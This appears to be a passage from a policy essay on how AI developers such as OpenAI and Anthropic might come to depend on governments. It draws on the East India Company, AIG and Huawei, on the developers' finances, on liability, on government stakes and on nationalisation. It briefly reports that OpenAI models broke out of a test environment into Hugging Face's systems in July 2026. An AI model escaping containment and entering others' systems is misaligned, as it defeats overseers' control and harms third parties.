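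The rest of the objection does not depend on that number. A jailbroken model that can help someone break into a hospital can do so whichever country built it, so a rival's progress is no reason to leave out the safeguard. Abiri writes mostly about governments that loosen their own rules. Home governments extend the same race to other countries when they make trade threats, because they are asking a host country to give up its own legislature's rule so that a foreign company can stay ahead of China.

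## How companies under pressure come to depend on the state

Most companies that ask their home government for help abroad could survive without it. A company in serious trouble may have no other source of help, and the government can then demand much more in return. The usual fear is that a company will suffer a shock it can't absorb and ask for help, that the government will attach conditions, and that the government's control will outlast the emergency.

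A government can demand more from a company whose alternatives are worse. Suppose a government rescue would preserve a stake worth 100 for the owners. If private lenders offer a deal that leaves the owners with 70, the owners should refuse any government offer that costs them more than 30. If the only alternative is a bankruptcy that leaves them with 5, the government can take up to 95. A company therefore gives up less if it asks for government help while private investors are still interested.

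A company can leave this sequence at any point. It can hold enough cash to survive the shock, raise money privately, refuse the conditions or repay the government. Government control need not be permanent, even when the state takes most of a company. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the American insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government took 79.9 per cent of the company. By the end of 2012 the government had sold all its shares, and officials put the government's overall profit at $22.7 billion.

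### The East India Company

The East India Company was a London trading company whose royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. By the 1760s it also had its own army and governed territory. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, who obtained the grant, expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. British ministers wanted a share, and from 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year.

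The surplus was disappointing. The army cost more than expected, and a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people in Bengal, perhaps several times as many. The Company's officials there also issued bills that the directors had to pay in London, where the warehouses were full of unsold tea. Shareholders nevertheless raised the dividend to 12.5 per cent in 1771.

In June 1772 the London banker Alexander Fordyce fled from his debts, and the bank failures that followed made credit scarce. The Company borrowed £400,000 from the Bank of England in July. Two weeks later it asked for another £300,000 and got only £200,000. In August the directors told the government that they needed a further £1 million.

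Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773, about 44 per cent of the Company's £3.2 million share capital. It suspended the Company's annual payment to the Treasury and limited the dividend to 6 per cent until the Company repaid the loan. The dividend limit cut the shareholders' yearly income from £400,000 to £192,000. The Regulating Act of the same year set conditions on how the Company governed.

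| Year | What the Company or its shareholders received | What the Company lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A loan of £1.4 million | Parliament named Bengal's first governor-general and his council, set up a royal court in Calcutta and gave ministers access to letters from India |
| 1784 | More time to pay customs duties | Under the India Act, a government Board of Control could direct its civil, military and tax affairs |
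| 1813 | Another 20 years of rule in India | Its monopoly of trade with India, though it kept the China and tea trades |
| 1833 | A dividend of 10.5 per cent from Indian taxes, or £630,000 a year | Its remaining monopolies and the right to trade at all |
| 1858 | The same dividend, until the state bought out the shares for £12 million in 1874 | Its rule over India and its army |

The East India Company repaid the loan of 1773 within the decade, but Parliament kept the new system of government and tightened it in 1784. Parliament had put the conditions into law, whereas the US government's control over AIG rested mostly on shares that it could sell.

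The loan explains the timing of this control better than its growth. Ministers had wanted a share of the Indian revenue since 1767, and Parliament had its own reasons to intervene after hearing stories of officials who came home rich from a starving province. The Company's two largest later losses could have happened even if it had not depended on the state for money. It lost its Indian monopoly in 1813 largely because other British merchants wanted to enter the trade, and it lost India in 1858 because of the great rebellion that had begun among its own soldiers the year before.

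The Company also kept growing after it lost control of policy. Its army had about 200,000 men by 1803, far more than in 1773. After 1833, its shareholders received a steady income from Indian taxpayers without the risks of trade. Investors in an AI developer might likewise give up control for a steady income, even if the founders cared more about keeping it.

### Huawei after 2019

In May 2019 the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on an export blacklist. From September 2020 foreign factories needed an American licence to make chips for Huawei with American technology, which cut Huawei off from its main chipmaker, TSMC of Taiwan. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group that included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Partly because of that sale, Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. It recovered to 862 billion by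 2024.

The Chinese state helped Huawei in several ways, but it is hard to say how much. Huawei reported about 6.6 billion yuan of government grants for 2022, only 1 per cent of its revenue. In 2020, state-owned China Mobile gave Huawei about 21 billion yuan of a 37 billion yuan order for 5G equipment, equal to 2.4 per cent of Huawei's revenue that year. An American chip industry association later estimated that Huawei was receiving $30 billion in state support to build chip plants. This estimate is much less certain than the other figures, and the association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers.

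China also protected Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, the daughter of the company's founder, by applying pressure that no private company could have. Canada arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It released them in September 2021, within hours of Meng's agreement with American prosecutors, but denied that the cases were connected.

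Huawei kept a good deal of independence. Its founder holds about 1 per cent of the company, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees. Critics say this is weak evidence of independence because Chinese unions answer to the Communist Party. Huawei's research spending is better evidence. It came to 161.5 billion yuan in 2022, about 25 times what the company received in government grants. But since 2023 Huawei has relied on the partly state-owned chipmaker SMIC for its best phone chips. It could probably do without the grants, but not without a domestic chip industry that the state has paid to build.

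Some host governments had distrusted Huawei well before 2019, and Meng's case made it harder for the company to present itself as an ordinary private business. But Britain changed its policy mainly because of the American restrictions. In January 2020 Britain planned to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In July it ordered operators to remove all Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, because its cyber security agency thought the restrictions would force Huawei to replace familiar chips with ones that were harder to check. Many governments in Africa, the Middle East and South-east Asia kept buying from Huawei.

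Huawei's case supports only part of the sequence. Sanctions clearly hit the company and the Chinese government clearly helped it, but neither has published a request for help or a set of conditions, and the government already had considerable power over Huawei before the sanctions.

### How much money AI developers need

Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that its adjusted operating loss also rose, to $10.9 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* adds that this loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. OpenAI's latest funding round had raised $15 billion by mid-November, enough to cover about four months of losses at that rate. The company had also raised $122 billion in March,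 so it was not about to run out of money.

But investors had become more careful. OpenAI had sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and settled for a smaller round at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

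Anthropic is in a stronger position. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) explains that most of this was an accounting charge. Its operating loss was $693 million. The company received about $79.4 billion from its share listing in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

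Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on infrastructure and computing power at about $5 billion in the third quarter. The new money would cover about five years of spending at that rate, even without revenue, though spending will almost certainly grow.

Private investors could therefore still finance both companies at the end of 2026. But the value they put on a company can change within weeks. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, but some were considering $1.1 trillion after American technology shares fell in early November.

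A shock could also begin with the developers' suppliers. Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites figures from the International Monetary Fund on 14 deals in which AI companies invested in their own customers or suppliers. The deals involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future sales. If one buyer can't pay, its supplier may be unable to repay its own lenders.

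CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI and other companies, has about $50 billion of debt. In November, insuring $10 million of that debt against default for a year cost about $1.3 million (1,314 basis points). Investors evidently saw a serious risk that the company would fail. If it went bankrupt, its data centres might keep running, since creditors would want them to keep earning money. But lenders could refuse to finance new ones, which would quickly hurt a developer with losses as large as OpenAI's.

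Developers can also turn to foreign investors instead of their home government. A group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February. Some of this money comes from other states, so a developer that takes it may come to rely less on the US government but more on Gulf governments.

### Competition, theft and liability

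Cheap foreign models threaten the income that investors expect. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked 2023 Google memo which argued that AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop rivals from catching up. Chinese developers now release strong models that anyone can download, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October. OpenAI has cut its prices, though it also competes with Anthropic.

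An American developer that is losing customers to a Chinese rival can use investors' money to cut prices and improve its models. It may also ask the government to ban the rival, which investors can't do. A ban would cost the Treasury nothing, but the company could come to depend on it as much as on a government loan. The ban would work mainly at home, since most other countries could go on using the Chinese models.

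Theft could destroy a developer's advantage much faster. The weights of Kimi K3 are 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. The weights of a closed model of the same size would fit on one too.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five levels of security. According to the report, no developer could yet reach the highest level, which would stop the most capable states, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Even a company rich enough to buy guards, isolated computers and good engineers can't buy secret intelligence about which employee a foreign service has approached. Private sources are less able to help with this pressure than with any other, and agencies that help protect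 the weights would learn a lot about the company.

Liability became a more urgent problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can pay for ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors in 2025 equals less than 2 per cent of what it raised from its listing. But insurers are reluctant to cover losses that could hit thousands of customers at once, and in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

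The government has started to help AI developers. On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber security incidents, according to *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an opinion article by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer. They call this a covert bailout, meaning support through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition instead of cash. That definition is too broad, since almost any favourable rule would meet it. But a liability limit does move part of the cost of an incident from the developer to the victims, and it doesn't appear in the federal budget.

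The nuclear industry shows that such help need not lead to state ownership. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of nuclear plants at $560 million per accident. Private insurers covered the first $60 million and the government promised the rest. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a fund that all reactor owners would pay into. The owners stayed private, but they could not run a reactor without a federal licence.

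### Shares, guarantees and cheap software

The US government already owns parts of many companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares, or rights to shares, since January 2025, worth about $30 billion. Some analysts think the legal authority for many of these deals is untested. In the largest chip industry deal, the government bought 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, mostly with money Intel had expected to receive as grants.

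The government's stake in Intel comes without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it can buy another 5 per cent of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which makes it expensive for Intel to leave the business the government cares about. The government has more direct control over U.S. Steel, where a single "golden share" lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions.

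In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Altman reportedly also wanted other developers to put similar stakes into a public fund. When TIME magazine later asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had held no such talks by July, and OpenAI appears to have reached no deal by early December.

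At the November valuation, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI gave the shares away, it would receive no cash to cover its losses, but it might gain official goodwill and, as Townhall argues, a reason to believe that the government would not let it fail. That argument is plausible but easy to overstate. The government did not rescue Intel's shares when the value of its stake in the company fell from as much as $61 billion to roughly $41 billion within weeks in the autumn of 2026.

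A stake would also give the government a conflict of interest when it regulates OpenAI. If officials delayed a dangerous model and the delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6.25 billion on paper.

A loan guarantee would tie a company and the state more closely together. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop" to help finance AI infrastructure. After an outcry she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had confused her point. Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. But OpenAI had already sought public money for the industry. In an October letter to the White House, it asked for a tax credit to be widened to cover AI data centres, and for loans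 or guarantees for manufacturers that supply them.

Suppose a developer borrows $20 billion for a data centre. Lenders charge 9 per cent without a government guarantee and 5 per cent with one, so the guarantee saves the company $800 million a year. If the company defaults and the chips and buildings sell for 40 per cent of the debt, the government owes the lenders the remaining $12 billion. That risk gives officials a strong reason to keep the company solvent and to tell it how to run its business.

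Developers have also offered the government discounts and pledged support for its research. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Anthropic made a similar offer, and Google charged 47 cents. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD together promised more than $1 billion to Trump's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, according to the Russian report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The government was expected to add $100 million.

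Such discounts may make agencies depend on developers. If an agency with 50,000 users later had to pay $30 a month per user, its bill would rise from a dollar to $18 million a year. It could switch to a rival, but its staff would have to learn a new system. Anthropic had offered the discount, but in February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using its products.

| Tie | Control it gives the government | Position in early December 2026 |
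|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI, on Intel's terms | Little formal control | Proposed, no deal known |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Exists at U.S. Steel, not known at any AI developer |
| Loan guarantee | Whatever conditions the contract contains, and much more after a default | OpenAI denies wanting one for its data centres |
| Discounted software | The ordinary power of a customer | Offered by several developers in 2025 |
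| Money for the Genesis Mission | Influence over how researchers use the donated resources | Promised in October 2026 |

A government can influence a company without formally controlling it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang less than two weeks after his departure in November 2026, reportedly after intense White House lobbying, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). The government owned no stake in Nvidia, which did not need its money but does need export licences. Horowitz also cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act against the board.

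### The politics of a rescue

An American developer can't count on a bailout. In late October 2026, progressive Democrats in the House of Representatives proposed a resolution calling on Congress to refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing collapse because of AI, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Failed companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and public money would support workers and savers instead. Some conservatives agreed, and Townhall urged Republicans to adopt the same position. But the resolution would not be binding, and legislators who oppose a bailout in good times may vote differently when pension funds are losing money.

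The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the supposed race with China makes the big developers too strategically important to fail. Officials could defend a rescue by saying that a bankrupt developer's engineers would scatter, or that foreigners might buy its technology. These risks are a better reason to control the sale of the model weights than to rescue the shareholders. The government could let another American company buy the weights and hire the staff, if one could afford to.

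### Nationalisation in the United States

Nationalisation would make a developer the property of the state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI, because no start-up could be trusted with it. A government could protect the weights with its own security services and stop domestic rivals from cutting corners to beat each other. Control would also rest with a president, whom voters can remove, rather than with the head of a private company.

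The objections to nationalisation are at least as serious. A government that owned the strongest AI could use it against its opponents, and the courts and journalists who might object would know less about it than about a listed company. Researchers might leave, and foreign customers would have even more reason to see American AI as an arm of the state. Chinese officials would probably respond by tightening control over their own developers, which would weaken the argument that nationalisation makes the race safer.

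Nationalizing AI developers would be hard. In 1952 President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $2.5 trillion in November, roughly half of what the federal government collects in a year. The government could wait for a crash and pay less, though by then it might be buying companies that private investors no longer wanted.

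The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the US government will increase its control over AI developers gradually. Officials would first require information about new models, then make some releases conditional on their approval, and later build secret versions with the developers and claim priority access to computing power. The government would seize companies only if these measures failed or in a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a military that could no longer work without a private company's models. The article describes a system like the defence industry, in which companies stay privately owned but the government is heavily involved. This is the most plausible prediction, because it gives officials most of what they want without the expense of taking over the companies.

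Supervised release is the mildest of these forms. Officials test a model before release and can delay it, while the company keeps its shares, staff and profits. The early access in the executive order of June 2026 is a voluntary version. Supervision deals directly with the danger that a new model will help criminals, but it does little about theft or about what a developer does with a model before release. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during an internal test. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies contain and use their models.

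### Nationalisation in China

The Chinese government could take over a developer much more easily, but it has less need to because it already influences developers through licences, state customers, computing power and informal instructions. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a takeover could make the companies less useful by driving away engineers and slowing work. The government might still take control if an important developer resisted it, or if a war over Taiwan or a sudden American lead made private control seem too risky.

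The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has unless the rights attached to the shares are known. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The US government owns 9.9 per cent of Intel but has no seat on its board.

Nationalisation would solve fewer problems in China than in the United States. The Communist Party doesn't need to own a company to stop it from refusing military work, and many Chinese developers publish their weights, which the state can't take back. The strongest case for nationalisation would be a secret model so capable that the party didn't trust any private manager with it, but there is no public evidence that such a model exists.

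### How to recognise dependence

A company depends on the state if it could not keep its position without state support. Governments subsidise many companies that would survive without the money. A tax credit for data centres, for example, might make OpenAI richer without making it dependent. Some of the evidence needed to judge whether a company is dependent is public.

| What to look at | Ordinary subsidy | State dependence |
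|---|---|---|
| Private lenders | They would lend without a guarantee, at a higher rate | They refuse to lend without one |
| Who gets the help | Any company that meets published rules | One company, at officials' discretion |
| Subject of the conditions | The project that receives the money | Products, managers or customers that have nothing to do with it |
| End of the support | The conditions end with it | The conditions stay, or the company has to ask again |
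| Refusing an official request | The company loses a contract | The company could not pay its debts or make its product |

Anthropic passes the last test for funding, since it raised a record sum after refusing the Pentagon's terms. It may fail the test for computing power, because its suppliers need American licences to sell many of their chips abroad and could not easily defy Washington on its behalf. Huawei is profitable, but it would fail the test if the Chinese state could stop SMIC from making its chips.

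OpenAI is the developer to watch for financial dependence on the state. Its operating losses are far larger than Anthropic's, and its investors have already offered less than it asked for. A funding round that private investors joined only after the government guaranteed their money would be much stronger evidence than a smaller round or a lower valuation, neither of which would show dependence. The evidence would be stronger still if officials also gained a say over which models OpenAI released or which countries it served.
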